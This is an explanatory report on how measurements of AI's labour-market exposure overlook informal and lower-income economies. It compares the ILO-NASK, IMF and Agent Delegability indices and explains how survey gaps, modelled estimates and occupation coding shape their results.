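# How measurements of AI's economic impact miss middle-income and informal economies

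## Informal work, weak statistics and three ways of measuring AI's effects

Measurements of AI's economic impact are estimates of how AI affects jobs, pay, output and people's welfare. Researchers build them from lists of the tasks in each occupation, labour surveys, AI companies' usage records, job advertisements and databases of reported incidents. Governments and international lenders use the results to decide which workers to train and to forecast growth.

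Most of this material comes from rich countries, or describes people with a registered employer, a contract and a payslip. But informal employment made up 57.9 per cent of all employment worldwide in 2025, a share that has barely changed since 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. A measurement that leaves out informal workers can overstate or understate AI's effect on a poor country, depending on which workers are missing.

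### Exposure, adoption and harm

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of a country's jobs, that AI could in principle perform or speed up. Researchers calculate it from descriptions of work rather than data on AI use, so a typist's job can score high in a town with no reliable electricity. The score also doesn't show whether AI will replace the worker in a task (automation) or help the worker do it (augmentation). A worker in a job with a high score could lose it, earn more or see no change.

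Adoption is observed use of AI by people or firms, and it can differ greatly from exposure. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, a World Bank data story, report that fewer than one in five workers in low-income countries have highly exposed jobs, and that ChatGPT use per internet user is 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. That ratio leaves out people who are offline, who make up a larger share of the population in poor countries, so the gap per inhabitant must be wider. Cost is one obstacle, since a 5GB mobile data package would take nearly half of what households in low-income countries have left after buying food. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also finds that lower exposure explains only part of developing countries' lag in adoption.

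To find out what AI use achieves, researchers have to compare workers with and without the tool, not just count users. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, summarises one such comparison by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,179 customer-service agents at a large software firm, 83 per cent of them outside the United States. Access to an AI assistant raised the rate at which agents resolved problems by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled agents. The study covers workers outside the US, but only in a firm that tracked their results, and nobody keeps comparable records for a market trader who asks a chatbot about prices.

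Harm is a bad outcome that AI has caused, such as a lost job, a pay cut, a fraud or a wrongly refused benefit. To measure it, a researcher needs a record of the outcome and a reason to blame AI for it, and poorer economies often lack the record. Even the unemployment rate is little help. Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* notes that Burkina Faso and Australia had roughly the same rate in 2025, around 3.5 and 4 per cent. People in poor countries cannot afford to go without work for long, so they take whatever irregular work they can find, and under international rules anyone who worked at least one hour for pay or profit in the survey week counts as employed. If a firm replaces a clerk with software and the clerk starts selling phone credit at the roadside, the clerk can lose most of their income without changing the unemployment rate, because they still count as employed.

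### Informal employment and the informal sector

The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the definitions that national statistical offices follow, adopted the current definitions of informality in 2023. According to WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, informal employment is work for pay or profit that is not covered, in law or in practice, by formal arrangements such as income tax, labour law and social security. The informal sector consists of businesses that produce for the market but that the authorities do not recognise. These businesses are typically unregistered, not legally separate from their owners and without full accounts for tax.

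An unregistered street trader has an informal job in the informal sector, because the stall is an informal business. A clerk at a registered, taxpaying firm has an informal job outside the informal sector if the firm has never reported the clerk to the social security office. Domestic workers without legal protection also have informal jobs outside the informal sector, because they work in private households.

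Writers often confuse the informal sector with informal employment. The Center for Global Development, for instance, places up to 80 percent of workers in most developing countries in the "informal sector", which is probably a figure for informal employment. The distinction matters for AI because the trader and the clerk do very different work, and the clerk spends much of the day on text and numbers, which current AI handles well. Informal work includes much more than selling vegetables and farming. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, a trade-press account of an analysis by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, reports that agriculture accounts for only about a third of informal jobs worldwide. In Timor-Leste and Cambodia more than half of public-sector jobs are informal, and in Brunei a quarter of informal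 workers have advanced education.

The World Bank classes countries as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income, based on income per person. It revises the list every year and had made the latest revision by July 2026, according to its *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026). The informality rates for three of these groups come from the ILO's 2026 trends report, as reported by Macao News. The country rates below come from the ILO's database.

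| Group or country | Informal share of employment | Year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 57.9% | 2025 |
| Low-income countries | 90.2% | 2026 report |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 83.4% | 2026 report |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 53% | 2026 report |
| Nigeria | 93.2% | 2024 |
| India | 88.4% | 2024 |
| Indonesia | 81.2% | 2023 |
| Mexico | 55.5% | 2025 |
| Brazil | 36.5% | 2024 |

The five countries in the table are all middle-income, but their informality rates range from just over a third to more than nine tenths, so an average for "middle-income countries" describes none of them well. For comparison, The Rio Times' *Mexico and Colombia Lead OECD in Labor Informality* cites ILO figures of 8.6 per cent for Poland and 2.2 per cent for Spain. It also reports that the global rate rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, and that there are 2.1 billion informal workers.

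Economic growth does not reliably shrink the share of workers in informal employment. India's share has stayed close to 90 per cent since 2014, according to an ILO study reported in *Informal Employment In India Remains Close To 90 Per Cent Since 2014* (Pathak, 2025). According to Our World in Data, close to 60 per cent of Colombia's workers are informal, even though industry and services provide more than 85 per cent of employment, a mix closer to that of a rich country.

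The percentages are less comparable than they look in a table. Some statistical offices ask whether the worker has a written contract, while others ask whether the employer pays social security contributions. The United States and Canada do not measure informal employment separately. *Statistical standards on the Informal economy* (Frosch, 2023) reports that by 2023 statisticians could estimate informal employment for more than 100 countries.

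### Labour-force surveys and occupation codes

Tax and payroll records cover mainly registered wage jobs, so most countries use labour-force surveys to find out what people do for a living. Interviewers from the national statistical office visit or call a sample of households and ask each person of working age whether they worked in the past week, for whom, and at what. The surveys also count street traders, as well as clerks in undeclared jobs if they answer frankly. Our World in Data warns that some people hide informal jobs because they fear the tax office.

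A coder then turns each description of work into a number. Most countries report employment using the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose current version, ISCO-08, has 436 detailed occupations. Someone who sells cooked food at a bus station gets code 5212, street food salespersons. The first digit, 5, covers all service and sales workers, so an analyst who has only first digits cannot tell the food seller from a supermarket cashier. Microdata, the individual answers to the survey, would usually let the analyst distinguish them, but not every government releases microdata.

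Rich countries and many middle-income ones now report survey results every year. India ran its main employment survey about once every five years until it introduced an annual one in 2017. Elsewhere the surveys are old. Prinsloo and Stacy calculate that the median low- or middle-income economy last ran a labour-force survey in 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so at least half of these economies have no labour-force survey from the period when generative AI could have affected anyone's job. Analysts can still use the old surveys to see how many clerks a country had, but not what has happened to those clerks since.

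Even when used only to count workers, an old survey goes out of date fastest in the countries where surveys are scarcest. The ILO projects employment growth in 2026 of 0.5 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 3.1 per cent in low-income ones, according to eTrade for all's account of the ILO's 2026 report. At 3.1 per cent a year, a workforce grows by almost a quarter in seven years.

The meaning of "employed" has changed as well. Growing food for one's own family counts as employment under a 1982 standard but not under the 2013 standard that succeeded it. Countries have switched at different times, and the ILO still converts its main international series to the older rule. The informality figures in Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) also follow the older rule, so they include subsistence farmers.

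### What fills the gap when there is no survey

Large parts of Africa and Asia lack regular, representative labour-force surveys, so the ILO publishes modelled estimates for them. Its statisticians convert the available surveys and censuses to common definitions, then fill the missing years using statistical models. These models use the country's own past data, data from countries nearby or at a similar income, and variables such as GDP, population and education. The statisticians test many versions of the models by hiding part of the known data, and keep the versions that best predict it.

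A technical annex by the ILO (2024), on women's and men's shares of labour income, gives an example of this. If a country has some data of its own, the regression includes a constant for that country, which captures its lasting differences from other countries. Statisticians use a regional constant instead when a country has no data. The resulting estimate describes a typical country in the region with the same GDP and population, and leaves out anything peculiar to the actual country's labour market.

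These estimates are the best available basis for regional and world totals, and they closely match national figures where surveys are regular. They deserve much less trust for a single country without surveys. Our World in Data found no public code or full list of variables, so outsiders cannot check how much of a figure comes from the country's own data. The models also sometimes treat sudden jumps as measurement noise and smooth them out, so they could hide a real change if AI wiped out a large part of a country's call-centre work in two years.

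An example from Nigeria, which concerns poverty and not jobs, shows how far a projection can miss. The World Bank used GDP to project the results of a 2018 survey forward and estimated a poverty rate of 34.8 per cent for 2022. A new survey later found that the 2022 rate was 41.8 per cent, seven percentage points higher.

The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators score each country's statistical system from 0 to 100. They use 51 indicators of how people use and obtain its data, which statistics it produces, which surveys and records it draws on, and what laws and funding support it. According to the World Bank's data blog, the scores cover 188 economies. Between 2016 and 2024, the average rose by 10 points in low-income countries and by 12 in high-income ones, so low-income countries fell further behind even though they improved. Burkina Faso, Senegal and the Philippines still perform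 as well as much richer countries, which suggests that institutions and steady investment matter a lot.

### From a task list to a global forecast

Most exposure figures come out of the same sequence of steps. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, a US government database that describes how Americans do the job. They rate each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up, and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. Next they multiply each occupation's score by the share of the country's workers who hold it, and add up the results:

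country exposure = (share in occupation 1 × score 1) + (share in occupation 2 × score 2) + …

Researchers calculate a world figure by averaging the country figures, weighted by each country's number of workers. To predict growth or job losses, forecasters then add assumptions about how many firms will adopt AI and how much each will save.

Measurements can miss people at every stage. The task list may give a Nigerian secretary the duties of an American one. The employment shares leave out workers whom no interviewer reached, and the world average leaves out countries without data. The forecast may use an adoption rate from rich countries where nobody has measured the local one. Comparing several exposure indices does not solve this. The World Bank's 2026 report finds that most of them are built in similar ways and correlate highly with one another. A mistake in the common method would show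 up in all of them, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

An invented country shows how much leaving workers out of a survey can change measured exposure. Of every 100 workers, 10 are clerks with an exposure score of 60 per cent, 30 are traders with a score of 20 per cent, and 60 are farmers with a score of 5 per cent. The country's exposure is 6 + 6 + 3, or 15 per cent. If the survey covers only towns and misses the farmers, clerks become a quarter of the workers counted and exposure doubles to 30 per cent. If the survey covers everyone but half of the clerks hide their undeclared jobs, exposure falls to about 13 per cent. If half of the farmers grow food only for their own families, switching to the newer definition of employment removes them from the count and raises exposure to about 19 per cent.

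### Absent countries, predicted countries and absent workers

Our World in Data's *Availability of unemployment estimates by source* (2025) lists Ukraine, Palestine and Sudan among the countries with no published modelled unemployment rate in recent years. Such gaps usually occur when war or upheaval has made even a prediction unreliable, but peaceful countries can lack data too. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) studies productivity more closely in 13 countries but leaves Côte d'Ivoire out of one comparison for lack of data. It is hard to tell whether missing countries raise or lower a world average. Including Sudan, which has many farmers, would probably lower average exposure to AI, while including Ukraine, which has a large software industry, might raise it.

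The figures for other countries are only predictions. They appear in the same column as the rest, so readers of the final chart cannot tell them apart unless the researchers mark them. Because the models use data from neighbours and from countries with similar incomes, they tend to make countries look more alike than they are. They can also make an argument circular. Suppose a researcher finds that exposure rises neatly with GDP across Africa. If the employment data for many of those countries are predictions that used GDP as an input, part of that pattern comes from the statisticians' model.

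The third problem, absent workers, arises inside countries that have real data. China's own unemployment figures typically cover only urban areas. Migrants who fear the authorities may refuse to answer an interviewer. According to WIEGO, official statistics measure waste pickers so badly that residents in some cities collect data on them directly. Sources other than household surveys leave out many more people. A survey of registered firms omits street traders, and a database of job advertisements omits jobs that employers fill through relatives. Undeclared workers are easy to miss even when their firms are registered. If a firm replaces an undeclared clerk with bookkeeping software, it files no notice of dismissal, because on paper it never employed her.

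## The ILO exposure index: one task list for every country

The ILO and NASK, Poland's National Research Institute, publish a global index of exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They launched the current version in May 2025. According to the ILO's press release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, 25 per cent of the world's employment is in potentially exposed occupations, and most of these jobs are more likely to change than to disappear.

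The index has one score for each occupation, which analysts apply in every country. A secretary in Lagos gets the same score as a secretary in Warsaw, so the exposure estimates for Nigeria and Poland can differ only because of how many people work in each occupation.

### From Polish tasks to four gradients

ISCO-08 covers the whole world but describes each occupation only briefly. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, therefore began with Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks and maps directly onto ISCO-08. They asked 1,640 workers to rate how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, and collected 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task. Experts then discussed and adjusted the ratings over several rounds. The researchers trained an AI model on the adjusted ratings and used it to score other tasks.

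The published index is much smaller than the list of Polish tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which applies the index to 141 countries, counts 3,265 task scores in the index's data file. The scores cover 427 of the 436 occupations in ISCO-08, an average of fewer than eight tasks per occupation. The AI model predicted all but 46 of them, so the workers and experts influenced the index mainly through the ratings that trained the model. Those ratings were opinions about what AI could do, and nobody timed an AI system on the tasks.

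Each occupation then gets two numbers, the average of its task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose two occupations each have ten tasks and an average score of 0.5. In the first, every task scores 0.5, while in the second, five tasks score 0.9 and five score 0.1. AI could do five of the second occupation's tasks almost entirely, but the employer would still need somebody for the other five.

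The ILO uses the two numbers to sort occupations into six categories. The headline figure excludes two of them, "not exposed" and "minimal exposure". The other four are called gradients. Occupations in gradient 1 have low average scores that vary a lot from task to task, while those in gradient 4 have the highest averages and little variation. The ILO associates the lower two gradients mostly with augmentation and the upper two with a growing risk of automation. Clerical jobs are the most exposed.

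Every worker whose occupation falls in any of the four gradients counts fully towards the 25 per cent. Gradient 1 includes some drivers, sales workers and craft workers, so a taxi driver adds as much to the total as a typist. Readers who take "exposed" to mean "at risk of replacement" will misread the figure most in poorer countries, where drivers and sellers far outnumber typists.

### Which countries the 25 per cent covers

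The exposed share of employment is 34 per cent in high-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income and 11 per cent in low-income countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a later ILO paper that adjusts the index for internet access and local tasks, reports these results and attributes them to the "ILO's global model". The press release mentions harmonised microdata but does not list which countries' employment figures came from surveys and which from predictions.

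Gaps in the ILO's public database give an idea of how much a model has to estimate. Murugan and colleagues looked for countries that report employment at the second digit of ISCO-08, which separates health professionals from teachers, for example. Of 167 countries with some data, they could use 141. Of the rest, nine still reported under the 1988 version of the classification, nine gave only the first digit, six had unreliable data, and two gave only totals or unclassified workers. The researchers had no usable figures for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

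A world figure that includes China must therefore use either an estimate of what Chinese workers do or data that the ILO does not publish in this form. China has more than 700 million workers, so an error in that estimate would noticeably change both the upper-middle-income and world figures, though the direction is unknown. The low-income figure probably relies heavily on the ILO's modelled estimates, since many low-income countries lack recent surveys.

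Some scores look odd even for countries with usable surveys. On Murugan and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 (no exposure) to 1 (full exposure), Somalia scores 0.259, higher than its neighbours Kenya (0.199) and Ethiopia (0.177), and higher than India (0.217). Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, also scores above India, at 0.241. Somalia and Niger probably don't have more office work than India. Their surveys may have missed many farmers and herders, or excluded people who produce food only for their own families, and either would raise measured exposure.

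### How the mix of occupations determines the result

A country's exposure is each occupation's share of workers times its score, summed over all occupations. In the invented country, 60 per cent of workers again farm, 30 per cent trade and 10 per cent work in offices, but this time none of the farm work is exposed. Trade and office work score 20 and 60 per cent, so the country's exposure is 0 + 6 + 6, or 12 per cent. If ten of every hundred workers leave farming for trade, exposure becomes 0 + 8 + 6, or 14 per cent. It rises because some people who used to grow maize now sell it, perhaps at the roadside, even though AI has not improved and nobody has started using it.

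Almost all the variation in exposure between countries comes from their occupational mix. According to Murugan and colleagues, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61 per cent of workers in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique. This white-collar share alone accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in exposure across countries, so it can be used to predict a country's exposure quite accurately without any task scores.

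The mix of occupations also explains why exposure differs between women and men. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries that Murugan and colleagues could compare, because more of them work in offices and sales. The pattern reverses in India and Pakistan because more women there work in farming and household businesses.

Because the mix of occupations matters so much, replacing one set of occupation scores with another barely changes the ranking of countries. Murugan and colleagues repeated their calculation with two indices built on US data, and the new country rankings had correlations of 0.99 with the original (1 would mean the same order). In *The Privilege of Exposure*, a study of India's 2025 labour force survey, Mishra (2026) compared rankings of occupations rather than countries and found somewhat weaker correlations, of 0.81 to 0.83, between the ILO index and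 two US-based ones.

This agreement partly reassures Mishra that the scores suit India, since the ILO index does not depend on American tasks. But Poland is also a high-income country, so its task list may describe Indian clerks no better than the American one does.

Mishra also finds that 54.8 per cent of employed Indians aged 15 to 65 have farm or elementary jobs, such as labouring, and describes these jobs as having essentially no exposure. The indices therefore predict that AI will make almost no difference to more than half of India's workers, which may underestimate its effect. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, reports an example from the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, of a farmer in India who cannot read but could identify a crop disease by pointing a basic phone at a leaf. Such a tool might save the farmer little working time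 but prevent the loss of a harvest, whose value exposure scores do not measure.

### Formal and informal workers in Latin America

A fixed occupation score also gives formal and informal workers in the same occupation the same exposure. Suppose half of the office workers in the invented country have contracts and use accounting software all day, while the other half do undeclared work and spend much of their time carrying documents and waiting in queues. The index gives both groups an exposure of 60 per cent. If the true figure for the undeclared half were 30 per cent, the office average would be 45 per cent and the country's exposure would be 10.5 per cent instead of 12.

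*The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025) applies four exposure indices to household surveys from 14 countries. One is the ILO's earlier version from 2023, for which OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 3,123 tasks from 0 to 1. On this index, informal workers' exposure is about a quarter lower than formal workers' under two definitions of informality. Informal workers average 0.238 and formal workers 0.309 under a definition based on the type of business and job, and 0.237 and 0.317 under one based on legal status.

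The whole gap comes from differences in the occupations that formal and informal workers hold, since formal and informal workers in the same occupation get the same score. Ciaschi and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the gap, which are that informal workers more often have manual jobs and that many run small businesses that make little use of digital tools. Only the first can affect their figures. If an informal shopkeeper uses fewer digital tools than a formal one, and AI could therefore do less of the work, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

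Coarse occupation codes hide further differences. The surveys of Brazil, Mexico and several other countries identify occupations only to the second digit, so the researchers averaged the scores within each two-digit group. The seller of cooked food at a bus station, code 5212, falls into group 52 with shop assistants, cashiers and call-centre sales staff, and receives the group's average score of 0.38. A vendor who sells socks a few metres away belongs to group 95, street and related sales and services, and scores 0.22. Their working days are much the same, but the food seller's measured exposure is over 70 per cent higher.

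The index also depends on how each country codes occupations. Group 95 contains 2.5 per cent of workers in Peru's survey and 0.00 per cent in neighbouring Bolivia's. Bolivia has street vendors, so its coders have probably put them in another group, most likely group 52. Moving 2.5 per cent of workers from group 52, which scores 0.38, to group 95, which scores 0.22, would lower Bolivia's average of 0.264 by only 0.004. The problem is much more serious for a study of street vendors, because they cannot be identified in the Bolivian data.

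Argentina has the highest average of the 14 countries on the 2023 ILO index, at 0.310, but its survey covers only urban areas. This has a limited effect because about 93 per cent of Argentines live in towns and cities. If the other 7 per cent all scored 0.2, roughly the score for commercial farmers, the average would fall to about 0.302, still the highest in the group. Leaving out rural areas would distort the average far more in a country where most people live in villages.

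The gap in exposure between formal and informal workers depends heavily on the index. On the 2023 ILO index, it is about 12 per cent of the distance between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring occupation groups. It is only about 2 per cent on an index that lowers the scores of occupations where AI is more likely to assist workers than to replace them. Much of formal workers' extra exposure therefore seems to be in jobs that AI could make more productive, such as professional and managerial jobs. An official who used only the first index might conclude that informality protects workers from AI, but on the second index the risk of replacement looks similar for both groups.

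### O*NET and the Agent Delegability Index

O*NET, the American database behind most other exposure indices, contains 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations in its current version, 30.2. In surveys, American workers rate how important each task is and how often they do it. This detail is valuable, and few other countries have anything similar. But only the United States uses O*NET's occupational classification for its statistics, so researchers who study other countries first have to match American occupations to ISCO-08, which changes the occupation codes but not the tasks listed under them.

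The Agent Delegability Index, published in October 2026, extends O*NET further than most indices do. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) estimate how much of each task a worker could hand over to an AI agent, a system that can browse the web, run programs and handle files on its own. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models rate every task at one of four levels. At the lowest level, an agent has no meaningful role. At the second, it assists a person step by step. At the third, partial delegation, it does substantial parts alone, but a person must still do or check something. At the fourth, full delegation, it completes the whole task.

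By this measure, people worldwide spend 35.2 per cent of their task time on tasks that an agent could at least partly take over, and 2.5 per cent on tasks it could take over completely. "Task time" is approximate because the researchers weight tasks by importance and frequency instead of measuring hours.

The index covers 146 countries. The ILO's database has employment by broad occupation for 173, of which 151 have data from 2019 or later. The researchers excluded Bhutan because its latest figures cover only soldiers and unclassified workers, and Suriname, Senegal, Comoros and Hong Kong because their occupational figures did not add up to total employment. They could use two-digit occupation groups for 126 countries and only the first digit for the other 20.

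| Income group | Countries | With two-digit data | Median survey year | Workers covered (millions) | Task time at least partly delegable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 53 | 46 | 2024 | 634 | 48.7% |
| Upper-middle | 43 | 37 | 2025 | 615 | 35.0% |
| Lower-middle | 33 | 28 | 2024 | 916 | 28.3% |
| Low | 17 | 15 | 2022 | 170 | 22.5% |
| All | 146 | 126 | 2024 | 2,336 | 35.2% |

The table covers 2.3 billion workers, a little under two-thirds of the world's workforce, judging by the ILO's informal employment figures. It must exclude China, which has more workers than the index's 43 upper-middle-income countries combined. The world figure of 35.2 per cent would fall to about 32 per cent if an agent could at least partly take over 25 per cent of the task time of the workers missing from the table, and would rise to about 39 per cent if that share were 45 per cent.

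Two-digit groups are broad, so the researchers need to know how many people work in each detailed occupation within a group. They use American proportions for high-income countries and Colombian proportions for all middle- and low-income countries. The index therefore assumes that sales workers in Burundi divide into shopkeepers, cashiers and stallholders as they do in Colombia. Giving every detailed occupation equal weight changes the world figure only slightly, to 34.9 per cent. But this check does not use local proportions either, so it does not measure how far Colombia's proportions differ from Burundi's.

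O*NET fits poorer countries worst in farming. Only 193 of its 18,796 task statements, about 1 per cent, belong mainly to skilled farming, forestry and fishing. These occupations employ 0.4 per cent of workers in the United States, 35 per cent in India and 73 per cent in Mozambique, according to Murugan and colleagues. A Mozambican farmer who works one hectare with a hoe does different work from an Iowa farmer, whose job the American list may describe well.

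Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested how far their results depend on American tasks by replacing the O*NET tasks with 8,229 skills from ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. With O*NET, the delegable share rises by 7.23 percentage points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of GDP per person, so a country with twice the income of another has a share about 5 points higher. With ESCO, the slope falls by more than a third, to 4.66, and the difference between the two countries shrinks to about 3 points.

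Farming accounts for little of this change. When the researchers use European skills for farming alone and keep American tasks for everything else, the slope falls only to 6.92. The rest of the drop comes from other occupations, and some of it may not reflect differences between Europe and America, because ESCO lists skills instead of tasks, each skill has equal weight, and only one of the two AI models rated them. ESCO also describes work in mostly rich countries, so the test shows that the slope depends on the choice of list, but not what the slope would be with tasks recorded in Mozambique.

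The choice of AI model matters even more for the world total. Using only Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings gives 35.3 per cent, while using only those of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gives 51.4 per cent. The published figure, 35.2 per cent, is close to the lower one because the researchers take the lower rating wherever the models disagree. People who rated a sample of 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers judged 46 per cent of them at least partly delegable, compared with 37 per cent under the models' combined rating. A co-author led that group, so the check was not independent, but it suggests that the published figure is a cautious reading of the researchers' own definitions.

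### Why the figures are 25, 40 and 35.2 per cent

The IMF's estimate that AI will affect about 40 per cent of jobs comes from a January 2024 study by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues. They used ILO data on 142 countries and found that almost 40 per cent of workers worldwide were exposed to AI, and some 60 per cent in advanced economies, according to Central Banking's *Generative AI set to profoundly change workforce*. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still used the figure in October 2026, when she warned that AI could improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40 per cent of jobs, Liu reports.

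The IMF study covers more kinds of AI than the ILO index. Its score links ten AI applications, including image recognition and translation, to 52 human abilities listed in O*NET. It counts workers as exposed if their occupation scores above the median for all occupations. The ILO index covers only generative AI and counts workers in occupations that fall into one of its four gradients. The Delegability Index covers AI agents and adds up task time instead of counting workers.

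These counting rules can produce very different percentages for the same people doing the same work. In the invented country, exposure averaged over all work is 12 per cent. If a researcher instead counts everyone in an occupation where at least 15 per cent of the work is exposed, all the traders and office workers qualify, and the figure is 40 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, only the office workers qualify, and the figure is 10 per cent.

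| | ILO–NASK index | IMF study | Agent Delegability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2024 | 2026 |
| World figure | 25% | almost 40% | 35.2% |
| Rich countries | 34% | about 60% | 48.7% |
| Counts | workers in any of four gradients | workers in occupations above the median score | time on tasks that an agent could at least partly do |
| Technology | generative AI | ten AI applications | AI agents |
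| Origin of tasks or abilities | Poland | United States | United States |

Whether an index counts workers or time also changes how farmers affect the total. Burundi scores 0.14, the lowest of the 141 countries that Murugan and colleagues rank. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers have low individual scores, but there are so many of them that they account for 69 per cent of Burundi's score. Under the ILO's rule, occupations below gradient 1 add nothing to the total, however many people work in them. Averages therefore make the poorest countries look closer to the rich ones than the ILO's headcount does.

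Researchers must also decide how much weight to give tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. A common practice is to give them half the weight of tasks that a general chatbot can already speed up. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) find that with this weight, their index for the United States counts fewer exposed workers than an influential index from 2023. When they give these tasks no weight, it counts more. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right. The choice is even harder for poorer countries, where a small firm may wait years for software that a large American company can buy today.

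The gap in exposure between rich and poor countries also depends on how exposure is defined. In an earlier IMF paper, *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) find that advanced economies are more exposed because more of their workers are professionals and managers. The differences shrink when the researchers account for jobs in which AI is likely to assist the worker.

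The three estimates of world exposure were 40 per cent in 2024, 25 per cent in 2025 and 35 per cent in 2026. AI systems improved throughout that period, so the apparent fall can only come from differences in what the researchers counted, and the later rise is not a reliable measure of progress either.

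## Adjusting exposure for local tasks and internet access

The indices in the previous section give a secretary in Lagos the same exposure score as one in Warsaw, on the assumption that both do the same work. To test that assumption, some researchers use surveys in which workers describe their tasks, some check whether workers have electricity or an internet connection, and one team asked a language model to judge every task country by country. The results suggest that fixed scores overstate exposure in poorer countries. The studies differ on whether AI is more likely to replace the exposed workers there or to help them.

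### What skills surveys record and whom they miss

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests how well people aged 16 to 65 read, calculate and solve problems. Interviewers also ask respondents how often their work involves using email, filling in forms, calculating prices, doing physical work for long periods, or solving problems that take at least 30 minutes to think through. Two people with the same occupation code can give very different answers.

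PIAAC covers only middle- and high-income countries. The World Bank asked similar questions of urban residents aged 15 to 64 in poorer countries through its STEP survey, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences added compatible questions to its China Urban Labor Survey (CULS). *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) combines data from the three surveys for 53 countries.

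| Survey | Countries used | Fieldwork | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC | 40, mostly high-income | 2011–2018 and 2022–2023 | low-income countries |
| STEP | 12 low- and middle-income | 2012–2014 | rural workers |
| CULS | China | 2016 and 2023 | rural workers |

Because STEP has no rural sample, Lewandowski and colleagues drop skilled farm workers from every country. Gmyrek and colleagues do the same in their 2026 ILO paper, which uses PIAAC and STEP for 46 countries. In Mozambique, where 73 per cent of workers are skilled farm workers, an average calculated this way would describe only about a quarter of the workforce. STEP also omits village shopkeepers and rural teachers, who probably use computers less than their urban counterparts. Both omissions tend to make poor countries look more exposed than they are. Lewandowski and colleagues reweight the answers so that each country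 has the right number of shopkeepers, but the answers about shopkeepers' work still come from those in towns.

The age of the data has the opposite effect. Most STEP interviews took place more than a decade ago, when fewer people used computers at work. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC in 13 high-income countries and found that exposure rose in all of them except Hungary between the 2010s and the early 2020s, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. If offices in Ghana have changed in the same way since the STEP interviews, the old answers understate current exposure there.

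The answers from poorer countries are also less detailed. PIAAC respondents choose from a scale of frequencies, while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. Gmyrek and colleagues report that, on average, 38 per cent of STEP respondents gave no answer to questions about reading at work, compared with under 1 per cent in PIAAC. To test the effect of the cruder questions, Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure using only the questions and answers available in STEP. The new country ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the original, so a country's rank depends noticeably on the questions in its survey.

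Like labour-force surveys, these surveys can reach informal workers, at least in the towns that interviewers visit. However, when Lewandowski and colleagues analyse which workers are more exposed, they include education, literacy, age, sex and industry but not informality, so their results cannot show whether an undeclared clerk does different work from a registered one.

### From survey answers to exposure scores

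Lewandowski and colleagues start from an index by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which is also the basis of the IMF's 40 per cent figure. The index is built from O*NET's ratings of how much each American occupation relies on abilities such as memorising or deductive reasoning, and few other countries have comparable ratings.

The researchers therefore looked for survey answers that could stand in for the ratings. Using American PIAAC respondents, they estimated how the answers to 18 questions relate to 35 of the abilities, with between three and eight questions for each ability. They then applied these American relationships to the answers of workers elsewhere:

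worker's exposure = average over the abilities of (AI's relevance to the ability × use of the ability, as predicted from the worker's answers)

Across American occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index, so the survey questions closely reproduce the index where it applies. The method still assumes that an answer means the same thing everywhere, so it assigns a Vietnamese bookkeeper who emails every day the same abilities as an American who does.

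With fixed American scores, workers in the least developed countries are on average about 0.5 standard deviations less exposed than workers in the United States. One standard deviation is the typical spread among American workers. With local answers, the gap grows to about 0.8. If American scores followed a bell curve, the average worker in the least developed countries would rank 31st from the least exposed among 100 Americans on the fixed scores and 21st on the local ones.

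### How much of the gap comes from tasks

Lewandowski and colleagues split each country's exposure gap with the United States into parts to separate the effect of local tasks from the effect of having fewer office jobs. Suppose 20 per cent of American workers are clerks with an exposure score of 60 and the rest score 20, for an average of 28. Suppose also that 10 per cent of workers in a poorer country are clerks with a score of 40 and the rest score 15, for an average of 17.5.

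Giving American workers the poorer country's scores lowers their average by 8 points, which is the effect of tasks. Giving them the poorer country's mix of occupations instead lowers it by 4 points. The two effects add up to 12 points, but the actual gap is 10.5. The 1.5-point difference is an interaction, which arises because the clerks whom the poorer country lacks would have had low scores there anyway.

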